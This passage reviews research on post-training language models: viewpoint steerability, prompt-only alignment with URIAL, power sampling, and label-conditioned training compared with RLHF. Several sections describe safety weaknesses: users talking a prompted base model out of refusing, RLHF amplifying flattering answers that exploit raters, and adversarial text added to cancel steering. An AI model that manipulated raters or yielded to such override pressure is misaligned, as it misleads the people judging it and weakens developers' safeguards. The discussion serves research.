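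A model that fails the recognition test may still have knowledge of the other view, though. Because the test requires a correct answer for both ends, random guessing would pass about 25% of the time, and Llama 3.1 passed only 11%. A score below chance suggests that the model often gave the trained action regardless of the prompt. Its written arguments for the other side also show that it retained a good knowledge of what that side would say.

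To repair the fully trained Llama models, the researchers gave them further SFT on recognition questions alone, with the correct answers for both ends, a method they call recognition tuning. Steerability rose from near zero to over 90% after a few training steps, and the default mostly stayed where the earlier training had put it. In free text, the models followed steering prompts slightly better than before any training, with an average score of 6.63 compared with 6.28. This quick recovery suggests that the earlier SFT had made the other view hard to reach without erasing it.

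The repair did not work equally well in all 12 copies. In one, the share of questions on which the model took the trained side by default fell to 35%. Another produced usable free-text answers only 21% of the time. Dierking and colleagues also acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from practice with the wording, because the recognition and steering prompts are worded almost identically. They trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

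A second experiment, on American survey questions, weakens the evidence for a link between recognition and steering. The two sides were very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans, whose majorities disagreed on the questions. Before training, the model recognised both groups' answers on 13% of political questions but followed both groups on 46%, so it could often answer as a group would even when it failed the recognition test. SFT towards one group then raised recognition to 33% but lowered steerability to 31%. Recognition tuning still helped, bringing steerability to 66%.

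### How far the results apply to deployed models

Developers don't train chat models on only one side of a value. Post-training data usually include many examples of a model doing what a system prompt or user asks, and those examples should preserve the steerability that one-sided training removed. GPT-4.1 mini is evidence of this, because it had already been through OpenAI's ordinary post-training when the experiment began and was still highly steerable towards both ends of each dimension.

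Real preference data are also less uniform than the data in the main experiment. Dierking and colleagues repeated their RLHF runs after reversing a quarter of the preference labels. At the smallest β, the models chose the trained side by default on 93% of questions, compared with 92% when the labels were unanimous. With 45% of the labels reversed, the figure was 70%. A large majority among raters can therefore produce nearly the same default as unanimity, though how much it reduces steerability is less clear.

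Despite these losses, post-training makes models much better at following ordinary instructions. Sorensen and colleagues gave models a description of what to generate, with no examples, and used a program to check the outputs. The instruction-tuned models produced valid outputs more than 70% of the time, and the base models less than 20%. Post-training therefore makes steering possible for users who type only a request, though base models did much better once the prompt contained three examples.

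Both effects may occur within a single training run. Dierking and colleagues cite work by Goyal and colleagues (2025) on what models do when the context contradicts a fact they have memorised. During instruction fine-tuning, the models' reliance on the context first rose and then fell. If the ability to steer a model by viewpoint also rises and then falls, the problem is too much post-training of a certain kind, and stopping earlier would help.

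There is little evidence on which stage of post-training makes a model harder to steer. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) tested Olmo 3 at each stage and found that DPO reduced steerability in both the Think and the Instruct lines. In the Think line, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then raised steerability above its level after SFT. But the method steers a model by changing its internal representations, not by prompting, and even the best score was very low. The base model scored zero, whereas base models do well on Spectrum Suite, so the two studies are probably measuring different abilities.

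### Viewpoints and personas in commercial models

Many researchers believe that chat models struggle to be anything other than a helpful assistant. In its review of earlier work, *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) states that when a user's intention conflicts with the model's habits as an assistant, the model often follows its habits. But recent tests of political viewpoints had more favourable results.

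Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, tested seven commercial models in May 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They wrote 12 system prompts that each described an ideology in the second person, at moderate to extreme strength. Under each prompt, and under a neutral one, each model answered each of 70 political questions ten times, choosing one of five labels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

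The prompt accounted for about 88% of the variation in the models' economic positions and 93% of the variation in their positions on social questions. Differences between the models' average positions accounted for less than 3%. The first two figures are high partly because the researchers chose prompts from across the political range. Still, a model whose positions stayed fixed would have stood out, and none did. Under the most authoritarian prompt, the average position on a scale from authority (0) to liberty (100) fell from about 56 to about 6. Neutral answers fell from 38% of the total under the neutral prompt to almost none under the extreme ones.

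The models were harder to steer when a prompt combined positions that don't usually go together. In a follow-up, Bućan and colleagues asked the models for four combinations of economic policy and government authority, such as left-wing and authoritarian. Four models moved into the requested quarter of the political map every time, but Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini stayed much closer to their usual positions. Six of the seven models came closer to the familiar combinations, left-wing with libertarian and right-wing with authoritarian, than to the others. The questionnaire may explain some of this difference, because its questions can link one issue to another. If the difference does come from the models, they will serve people with conventional views better than someone like a devout socialist who wants strict public morals.

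The study didn't include base versions of these models, so it can't show whether post-training made them less steerable. It does show that models with extensive post-training can still be highly steerable, at least when the prompt spells out the viewpoint and the model only has to pick a label.

Models adopt a viewpoint much more easily when it is spelled out. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate users, separates following an explicit instruction, such as "Adopt the viewpoint of an environmentalist", from keeping to a persona whose behaviour the model has to infer. For example, a woman might mention that her mother raised four children and nursed her own parents at home, without ever saying that her family puts duty before freedom. The model has to work out what these details imply for its advice. Bućan and colleagues note that Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found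 demographic descriptions surprisingly ineffective at shifting a model's opinions. Such descriptions also leave the model to infer what someone thinks.

Models were also weak at inferring behavior from a role in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), which compared how people and models choose goals while learning. The prompt told the models to act as human participants but didn't describe how such participants behave. It had little effect on most measures and models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the few to change noticeably, became less repetitive than the people it was meant to imitate.

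## How far can a prompt take a model that has had no fine-tuning?

With a prompt of about a thousand tokens, a base model can answer a single question almost as well as some fine-tuned chat models. It does clearly worse when the user asks a second question, and most official chat models still beat it. This technique, called in-context alignment, uses only the prompt to make the model behave like an assistant and leaves its weights unchanged. If it worked well enough, developers could drop preference training altogether, the stronger of the two claims about replacing it.

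### Fourteen invented conversations

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version from Anthropic, which put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before each request. The assistant in them was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations quickly, before the team had built any tests. After 14 such conversations, the most likely continuation of a fifteenth is another polite and accurate reply.

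The team wanted a model that was helpful, honest and harmless, and tested the prompt on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The prompt made the models better at picking the more suitable answer from each of about 200 pairs, and larger models did better with it. The models also improved on the questions about harm, even though the assistant never refused a dangerous request in the prompt's 14 conversations. The prompt lowered small models' scores on programming problems but raised those of the two largest.

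People who chatted with the models preferred the full prompt to one with a single conversation. They didn't compare it with having no prompt, because a base model without one would not have kept to a dialogue format. The paper also had no RLHF model to compare it with. Askell and colleagues doubted that prompting would go far enough, because a prompt may only get a model to imitate the kind of text it has read, and honesty requires more than imitation. For example, a model that imitates an honest-sounding person may imply that it can book a flight when it can't.

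### Which tokens fine-tuning changes

The superficial alignment hypothesis may explain why so little text has such an effect. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023 after fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model into a good assistant with only 1,000 examples. According to the hypothesis, a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly selects a manner of answering that the model already has. If so, a prompt might select the same manner.

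In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 token by token. They had the chat version answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base version the request and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat version's next token. The base version ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time.

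The tokens the base model ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carried facts seldom differed. The base and fine-tuned versions differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

These percentages understate how much fine-tuning changes the model. The base model always continued text that the chat model had begun, so it never had to produce the earlier tokens itself. In a 300-token answer, 7.8% is about 23 tokens, and one of them can change the rest of the answer. For example, a reply that starts with "sorry" will probably end as a refusal, and the choice to refuse affects more than style.

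### URIAL and its scores

Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt, URIAL, to give the untuned model the manner it lacked. It describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gives three questions with answers. The questions are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and how best to torture a friend who stole money. The answers imitate ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where one is useful, and a closing remark. The answer about the friend declines to help and suggests calmer options. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every request.

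GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 800 ordinary requests on five qualities, such as helpfulness and accuracy, each from 1 to 5. ChatGPT scored the safety of their answers to 200 harmful requests. The table gives the averages.

| Base model | With a bare question-and-answer template | With URIAL | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
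| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the two stronger base models, the prompt did better than the developers' own fine-tuning. It also avoided some of fine-tuning's side effects. The chat version of the largest model refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, and Mistral's fine-tuned version had apparently lost the information that Facebook's parent company changed its name.

People agreed with the GPT judges' preferences 87.8% of the time, which is reassuring. But the judges had been through preference training, and Lin and colleagues wrote their examples in the style that such training rewards. A high score therefore shows that the base model can imitate that style, but it is weaker evidence that the advice is equally good.

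### The second question

The result held up less well on other models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on nine base models, including the base version of GPT-4. The test was MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each reply from 1 to 10. In all nine cases, the official fine-tuned model had a higher average score than the base model with URIAL. The table shows five of these comparisons.

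| Model | First reply, URIAL | First reply, fine-tuned | Second reply, URIAL | Second reply, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first reply, URIAL beat fine-tuning only with the two models in the top rows, the same two as before. This seems to be because their developers' fine-tuning was weak. Mistral's next version scored more than a point higher on the first reply with fine-tuning than with URIAL, and the newer Llama models show similar gaps.

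On the second reply, the gap ranged from 0.4 to 4.0 points. URIAL's examples all stop after one exchange, so the prompt gives the model no pattern for a follow-up. Zhao and colleagues kept URIAL's examples unchanged and added three two-exchange examples from another source, with a line of text between the two groups. This raised the second-reply score from 5.31 to 6.71 for Llama 3.1 and from 5.55 to 6.31 for Mistral's version 0.2, closing roughly half of each model's gap.

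Some of URIAL's success also came from the settings used to draw tokens. Lin and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the model always took its most likely token, and penalised repetition. With these settings, Mistral v0.2 scored 6.61 on first replies with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. A base model gives some probability to unsuitable tokens, and a single one can send the text off course, so avoiding them helps a great deal. The fine-tuned model scored about the same with every setting.

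Temperature 0 makes a bare base model usable, but it also makes the model give the same answer every time, which is a problem for anyone who wants a base model for its variety. URIAL eases this conflict, since its scores stayed nearly constant until the researchers sampled from the model's full, unmodified distribution.

First-reply scores rose until the prompt held about 20 or 30 examples, then levelled off, even though Llama 3.1 had room for over 200. Choosing examples carefully worked better than adding more. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example and kept the one that raised the MT-Bench score most, then chose a fifth and a sixth in the same way. Llama 3.1 reached 7.81, still below the official 8.27. Part of that gain is probably specific to MT-Bench, because the search picked examples by their effect on that score. The fourth example chosen for Mistral slightly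 lowered its score on a different benchmark.

The answers in the examples seem to matter most. Removing URIAL's written rules made no clear difference, and removing the questions while keeping the answers lowered Mistral's score by only 0.05 points. But pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered it by almost two points.

Zhao and colleagues also used the same examples for SFT. With few examples, prompting did as well as SFT on first replies. On Llama 3.1 it did better, and SFT needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match a prompt with 20 or 30. But the models trained with SFT also improved on second replies, although their training examples too were only single exchanges. Someone with thirty good examples and no budget for training can reasonably put them in the prompt, at least for a service that answers one question at a time.

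### One long answer in place of several short ones

If a prompt can recover a chat model's answers from its base model, fine-tuning may have removed less than the drop in output diversity suggests. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that much of the variety missing across answers now appears within each answer. Suppose a base model answers the question about the mother five times. Two replies say to take her in, one recommends help at home, one recommends a care home, and one turns into forum chatter. A chat model gives five long replies that each discuss all three options, so its replies are much more alike even though no option has disappeared.

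Lake and colleagues tested this with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in three forms: the base model alone, the base model with URIAL, and the official chat model. They used 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics and 50 open questions from people seeking advice or information, and drew five answers to each. They measured similarity as the share of distinct words that two answers have in common. On the disputed questions, similarity rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.23 with URIAL and 0.36 for the chat model. Average answer length rose from 37 words for the base model to 203 with URIAL and 412 for the chat model.

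They then looked for useful content that only the base model had given. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model answer was and how much of it the chat model's answer covered. The chat model usually covered the content of the helpful answers, and the answers it covered least tended to be unhelpful. On the disputed questions, most of the base model's answers took only one side. The chat model presented both sides much more often, and more consistently from one answer to the next.

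In the roadmap's terms, the chat model is less distributionally pluralistic and more Overton-pluralistic. This is compatible with the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which concentrates probability on the whole answer that raters like best. If raters prefer an answer that discusses the care home along with the other options, optimisation favours that answer, so the model still mentions the care home.

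A fall in output diversity therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has lost breadth of viewpoint. The large losses that Karouzos and colleagues measured on contested values could be partly due to similar two-sided answers replacing many one-sided ones. This explanation doesn't extend to tasks where one response can't include several alternatives, such as ending a story, picking a random number, or simulating a survey, which needs separate respondents with separate opinions.

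Even for advice, the evidence is limited. GPT-4 judged which answers were helpful, and because it was trained on preferences, it may mark down an unusual view that some families would have wanted to hear. Lake and colleagues tested the coverage claim on only one small model and two sets of English questions. They also caution that they can't detect views missing from the base model.

Their other experiment tested how closely a base model can imitate its chat version. The prompts contained three example questions with the chat model's answers, and the most effective prompt also included a short summary of the answer to be imitated. For each question, the researchers used whichever of five base-model answers was most similar to the chat model's answer. With the summary, that similarity was 0.33 on the open questions, compared with 0.34 between two answers from the chat model. On the disputed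 questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

They conclude that fine-tuning brings out behaviour that the base model already had. The comparison is generous, though, because it sets the best of five attempts against an average. The summary also required the chat model to answer first, so the method shows what a base model can produce but cannot replace the chat model. Without the summary, similarity on the disputed questions reached only 0.27.

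### How much information the base model needs

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis, including Lambert, point out that many abilities keep improving with more fine-tuning data, which shouldn't happen if fine-tuning only selected a format. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) reply that the hypothesis needs a precise measure. They use the length of the shortest program that brings a model to a given score. The program may contain a compressed prompt, training examples or extra weights, so all three can be compared in bits.

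A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, was enough for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to solve 72.2% of a set of school maths problems. None of the three base models tested solved more than 29.6% unaided. Prompts gave the best results among very short programs, but fine-tuning on examples did better once longer programs were allowed. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its highest maths score and 25 million to reach its highest score for following instructions. URIAL's text is roughly 30,000 bits before compression.

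After post-training, the models needed almost none of this. They reached similar or better scores with programs of about 10,000 bits, and longer ones hardly helped. (Their post-training had included practice data for both tasks, which may explain part of the change.)

Vergara-Browne and colleagues give no threshold for what counts as superficial, so their definition makes the hypothesis a matter of degree. On these figures, a short prompt gives a base model a good part of the improvement, but the rest takes far more information than such a prompt holds. Their estimates are upper limits, however, so someone may still find a shorter program. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that in some models, including Gemma 3 and the Think line of Olmo 3, post-training reduced the information available at the point where the model answers, so post-training did more than choose a format.

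### Reasoning from a base model

A similar dispute concerns reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Some researchers think it only makes a model more likely to give solutions that its base version could already find. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get those solutions out by changing how they drew text from the model, with no training and no examples. Their method, power sampling, gives each complete answer a probability proportional to

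p(answer | prompt)^α

where p is the base model's own probability and α is greater than 1.

Power sampling sharpens the distribution over whole solutions, while lowering the temperature sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model has three possible solutions to a problem, one starting with algebra (40% probability) and two starting with geometry (30% each). Geometry is the more likely first step, at 60%, and a low temperature equivalent to α = 4 raises that to 84%. But the algebra solution is the most likely of the three, and power sampling at α = 4 raises its probability to 61%.

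Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program picks a random point in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and usually keeps the new version if the model assigns it a higher probability. They report that this nearly matched reinforcement learning on competition maths and beat it on programming problems, which the reinforcement-learning model had not been trained on.

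The original sampler is slow. If the text is divided into 16 blocks and the model makes ten rewrites per block, each replacing on average half of the text so far, it generates about 43 times as many tokens as for an ordinary answer. Later versions are faster. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, rewrite mainly at points where the model's predictions are uncertain, and report that this is up to 12.6 times faster with similar accuracy. *Power-SMC* (2026) generates several candidate answers in parallel, and equalled or beat the original sampler in 13 of 16 tests.

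Power sampling has since shown a limit on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the 4-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 with a copy that had gone straight to reinforcement learning on maths. On 120 problems from the AIME, a demanding American competition, training raised accuracy on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling brought no consistent gain on these problems. On an easier set, it added 2 to 4 percentage points, while training added about 13 for the same Qwen model.

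They then let the base model write the solution but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two preferred different tokens. These substitutions affected about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, alone raised its accuracy to 13.2%, recovering about a third of the improvement. Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules, to prompt a second look, did not reproduce the effect of the trained model's later token choices.

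So the base model could write nearly all of a correct solution but made the wrong choice at a few decisive points. Whether one calls that an ability it already had or one that training supplied, a prompt can set the opening, but the person writing it can't foresee the later choices. The mixture also kept more variety than the trained model. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Running the mixture requires both models, so it can show where the base model goes wrong but can't replace training.

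Karan and Du say that power sampling avoids the loss of diversity that reinforcement learning causes, but they measured diversity by how many problems a model solves when given several attempts. For open questions, the formula suggests that power sampling would reduce diversity, because it widens the gap between common and rare answers in the same way as typicality bias. At α = 4, two equally good pieces of advice that the base model gives in a ratio of 60 to 40 end up at 84 to 16, so the model's advice would narrow even without a reward model.

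### The cost of a permanent prompt

Fine-tuning costs money once, while a fixed prompt adds a cost to every request. A provider can reduce this cost by caching, which means processing the prompt once and storing the result for later requests. URIAL's prompt suits caching because its text never changes, unlike prompts that include different examples for each question.

Suppose, using invented prices, that the model costs $1 per million input tokens, $0.10 per million cached input tokens, and $5 per million output tokens, and that each question has 25 tokens and each answer 300. Askell and colleagues' prompt would be about 6,900 tokens if its words were as long as URIAL's.

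| Prompt | Cost of a million requests, no caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,525 | $1,525 |
| URIAL (1,011 tokens) | $2,536 | $1,626 |
| Askell and colleagues' prompt (about 6,900 tokens) | $8,425 | $2,215 |

URIAL adds about 7% to the bill with caching and 66% without it. Longer answers also add to the bill. The chat version of the largest Llama 2 wrote 258 words on average, compared with 171 for its base version with URIAL. At these prices, the extra words cost about $650 per million requests, more than six times the price of the cached prompt.

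The context window used to limit prompts more than cost did. Askell and colleagues used models with a window of only 8,192 tokens, and their prompt took up most of it, which was one reason they looked for a way to train the prompt's effect into the weights. Llama 3.1 has a window of about 128,000 tokens, so a prompt of a few thousand tokens now leaves plenty of room.

### Long tasks and determined users

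Lin and colleagues say that coding, maths and interactive agents may still need fine-tuning. An agent works through a task over many steps, calling tools in an exact format, reading the results and correcting its mistakes. None of these studies of in-context alignment measured how well a prompted model does this, and the drop on a single follow-up question is a bad sign for a task with hundreds of steps. Two-exchange examples reversed part of the drop, so longer examples of agents completing tasks might help too, but they would make the prompt much longer.

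The safety results cover only plain harmful requests. Llama 2's smaller base model scored 1.57 out of 5 for safety with the bare template, 4.29 with URIAL's three examples and 4.97 with eight, compared with 5.00 for its chat version. Zhao and colleagues did not study safety. Nobody in this line of work measured how a prompted base model behaves when a user repeatedly tries to talk it out of refusing over a long conversation.

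Users may be able to override a base model's prompt easily. The model treats the developer's prompt and the user's message as parts of one document and uses both to predict what comes next. If a user writes enough text in which the assistant gives in, the assistant becomes more likely to give in again. Fine-tuned models have this weakness to some degree, but their developers can train against it, whereas the developer of a prompted base model can only add to the prompt.

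## Can a model learn to follow a quality label instead of maximising a reward?

A model can learn to write highly rated text when the prompt includes a high rating. Label-conditioned training teaches this by putting a quality rating in front of each training text. In small experiments, it has worked about as well as reinforcement learning.

For the question about the mother, a training example might start with "Rated 9 out of 10", followed by the daughter's question and a reply that geriatric nurses scored 9. Another might have the same question under "Rated 3 out of 10", with a reply that tells her to stop fussing. The model learns from both by ordinary next-token prediction, with the rating as part of the preceding text. RLHF would make the curt reply less likely in general. Label-conditioned training makes it likely after a 3 and unlikely after a 9, so the model can still produce either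 kind of reply, depending on the rating in the prompt.

### From control codes to SteerLM

*CTRL* (2019) described a model that learned p(x | c), the distribution of texts x that follow a control code c. The model had 1.6 billion parameters and about 50 codes, according to *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which used it as a baseline. One code marked reviews, and adding a high or low score to it produced a favourable or unfavourable review. Users could ask only for what the developers had labelled. For example, five of the seven topics in the *Plug and Play* comparison had a matching code, but the military and space did not.

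In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to video games and simulated control tasks. They trained a model on recorded sequences of situations, actions and rewards to predict the next action given the total reward still to come. To make it perform well, they gave it a high target reward. It matched or beat leading methods for learning from such recordings.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) brought these ideas back to language models and added a loop. The model writes continuations of many prompts, and a program scores them and sorts them by score into five equal groups, each with its own label. The model trains on all five groups, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the original model. It then writes more text given the best group's label, and the cycle repeats. The groups are relative, so as scores rise, a text needs a higher score to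 earn the top label.

Lu and colleagues used the loop to make GPT-2 less toxic, with a toxicity classifier from Google as the reward. They compared it with PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm, on 10,000 harmless prompts with 25 continuations each.

| Model | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) | Variety of word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 52.0% | 11.3 | 0.85 |
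| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 | 0.80 |

Quark's texts were slightly less toxic and slightly more fluent than PPO's, but Quark lost the same small amount of variety. When people compared the two models' texts on these prompts, they picked each model's text as less toxic equally often.

The rest of the prompt can outweigh a label even when the label has a large effect. In another of their tests, a Quark model trained to write positively did so 95% of the time after a neutral opening but only 47% of the time after a negative one, compared with 50% and 0% for the original GPT-2.

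In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed replacing RLHF with labels that users could control. They objected that RLHF builds in values that users can't change when they use the model, and that its reward models usually learn from a single score. In SteerLM, one model learns from human ratings to predict several qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness and humour. It labels a large set of conversations, and a language model then trains on the labelled answers. A user who wanted plain advice could ask for maximum helpfulness and no humour.

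NVIDIA, where Dong and colleagues work, reports that its 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model scored 655.75 on a benchmark of chat answers, compared with 612.75 for a 30-billion-parameter Llama model trained with RLHF. This doesn't show that labels work better than RLHF, because the figures are the company's own and the models differed in more than their training method.

*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that nothing in the original SteerLM method makes the answers match the requested qualities. Its revised version draws several answers for each request and trains the model towards those that best fit the label. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM moved far from the SFT model and reached a very large perplexity, which didn't happen with DPO. That version differed from the original in several ways, and those differences may be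 the cause.

### Steiner's case for labels

In 2022, the AI researcher Charlie Steiner argued that labels were a better choice than RLHF for the language models of the time, mainly because they preserve more variety. RLHF trains a model to steer towards text that scores well, so it removes any variation that lowers the score. A label-trained model learns to reproduce the whole range of text that earned a given rating. Steiner thought this much better for people who want several suggestions to choose from, or who are looking for something they would recognise but can't describe.

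He also expected a model that follows labels to exploit raters less. RLHF trains a model towards the highest score available, even if reaching it means exploiting people's biases. With a label, a user can ask for a high score that ordinary human writers still regularly achieve. The model then imitates the kinds of text that usually earn that score, most of which do so without exploiting raters. Researchers call this approach quantilisation, which means choosing at random from the better part of ordinary behaviour.

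Steiner himself had reservations about this approach. Learning what text looks like at every rating is harder than learning to score well, and models usually do worse on harder problems. Following a label can still lead a model to exploit raters to some extent, and more so as the requested score becomes more extreme. He also doubted that the advantage would matter much for agents that act in the world, because they have less need to produce a variety of typical plans.

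### One update at two strengths

Bayes' rule gives the distribution that a perfectly trained model would follow under the label "good":

P(answer | good) = P(answer) · P(good | answer) / P(good)

Suppose a base model answers the question about the mother by advising taking her in (50% of the time), advising a care home (30%) or drifting into forum chatter (20%). Raters call these responses good 60%, 50% and 10% of the time. Multiplying each response's probability by its chance of being called good gives 0.30, 0.15 and 0.02, which add up to 0.47. Dividing each product by that total gives the probability of each response given the label "good", about 64%, 32% and 4%.

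*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* shows that RLHF makes an update of the same form. The reference model serves as the prior. The best RLHF model multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), which serves as the evidence. If the reward r is the logarithm of the chance of a good rating, this factor is that chance raised to the power 1/β.

| Answer | Base model | Chance of a good rating | Label "good", or RLHF at β = 1 | RLHF at β = 0.1 |
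|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take her in | 50% | 60% | 64% | 91% |
| Care home | 30% | 50% | 32% | 9% |
| Forum chatter | 20% | 10% | 4% | practically none |

The two methods have the same target at β = 1. (Any reward with an upper limit can be treated as the logarithm of a probability, because subtracting a constant from every reward for a prompt can make them all zero or less without changing the best model.) At β = 0.1, the power is ten, which gives the same update as Bayes' rule would if ten independent raters had all approved the answer. A developer could also request this update with a label. Given "All ten raters approved", a perfect label-trained model would also recommend the care home only 9% of the time.

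The dispute over labels and RLHF is therefore partly about how strongly to update the model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the KL penalty as controlling this strength. A strong penalty gives a modest update, while a weak one amounts to treating the reward as almost certainly true. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for any β and applies it to whole sequences of an agent's steps.

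The difference in strength also explains much of why RLHF exploits raters more than the label does. Suppose the base model also gives, once in 10,000 times, an answer that flatters the daughter so skilfully that every rater approves. Such answers appear about once in 4,700 times under the label "good", about once in 34 under RLHF at β = 0.1, and almost every time at β = 0.01.

The label does less damage because it can't multiply any answer's probability by more than 1/P(good), which is about 2.1 here. This limit rises as the label gets stricter. If only one answer in a million qualifies for a label, the label can make a manipulative answer up to a million times as likely, which supports Steiner's warning about extreme scores.

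Even when their strengths are set equal, the two methods aren't interchangeable, because RLHF fixes one strength in the weights, whereas a user can change a label with every request. A model that has learned what harmful answers look like, and which label produces them, will also write them for anyone who can supply that label. Lu and colleagues suggest that developers delete the low labels' numerical representations before releasing a model, though they don't claim that this removes the behaviour completely.

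### Labels from the start of training

A base model learns to imitate everything in its data, including insults and leaked addresses, and developers then try to train out the worst of it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried using labels throughout pretraining instead. A program scored each sentence or line of the data, and the researchers put a special token in front of it to mark it as good or bad. When they later had the model write text, they gave it the good token first.

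The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters, tiny even for the time, on 3.32 billion tokens. They trained separate models to avoid toxic text, to avoid personal information, and to follow a style guide for Python code. A toxicity classifier, a detector of personal details and a style checker scored the training text, so no person rated it, despite the paper's title.

The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with labels. The researchers also tried four other ways of using the scores. One of these, discarding low-scoring documents, reduced unwanted text nearly as well as labels and did slightly better on code style. But on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method, whereas labels let a model learn from bad text without imitating it by default.

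To test whether timing mattered, Korbak and colleagues also switched some models to labels partway through ordinary pretraining. The score for leaking personal information was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 when they began halfway, and 0.0023 when they covered only about the last tenth of training. Early labels also gave more protection when another model wrote prompts designed to provoke bad output. After ten rounds of such prompts, the model with labels throughout leaked about as much as the late-labelled model had after one. But its scores were still rising, so a persistent attacker would have got further.

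The study supports using labels early in training rather than late, but it doesn't compare them with RLHF done well, which is the comparison that matters most for replacing RLHF. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out because their results couldn't compete with supervised fine-tuning. The models trained with labels also solved fewer programming problems than ordinary ones, and their choice of words was somewhat less varied, though it did not collapse.

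In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues inserted a warning label into harmful passages during pretraining, so that their 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to predict the label where harm was likely. When the model writes, a search procedure chooses continuations that make the label unlikely, so no one has to request good text.

The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. Training combined the tag with other measures, such as filtering the data, rewriting harmful web pages as educational material, and adding conversations in which an assistant refuses dangerous requests, so the tag's own contribution is probably much smaller. The model also refused some harmless requests. Maini and colleagues report that a model that learns such tags only in fine-tuning easily loses them when someone fine-tunes it again, even on harmless data.

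### Keeping the label apart from the text

A label at the start of a prompt is only more text, and later text can outweigh it, as the negative openings did in Lu and colleagues' test. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the problem with a formula for a model that has no label and has to guess one from the context:

P(next token | text) = the sum, over all labels, of P(next token | text, label) · P(label | text)

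Whoever writes the text controls the second factor. A few sentences in the style of a forum post make the label "forum" more probable, so the model starts to write like a forum post. If the label is supplied directly, the model doesn't have to infer it from the text.

Castillo and colleagues built a 3-billion-parameter model that receives its labels through a separate channel. The part of the model that generates text can read this channel but can't change it. The 844 labels describe features of the coming passage. The researchers derived them from patterns inside another model, so they did not have to choose a short list by hand. They also spliced unrelated pieces of text together in the training data, which made the preceding text a poor guide to what came next, so the model had to rely more on the labels.

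To test whether an attacker could cancel the steering by adding text to the request, another language model was used to propose up to eight additions for each of 50 concepts. Under these attacks, the new model kept 92% of its original score for expressing the requested concept. Qwen2.5, a much more capable chat model of the same size, kept 26% when steered by an ordinary prompt.

A fairer comparison used Pythia, an older model of similar size and ability. It kept 73% after being fine-tuned to follow SteerLM-style labels in its prompt. Against a second attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, those labels failed on 11 of 33 concepts and the separate channel failed on 2 of 37.

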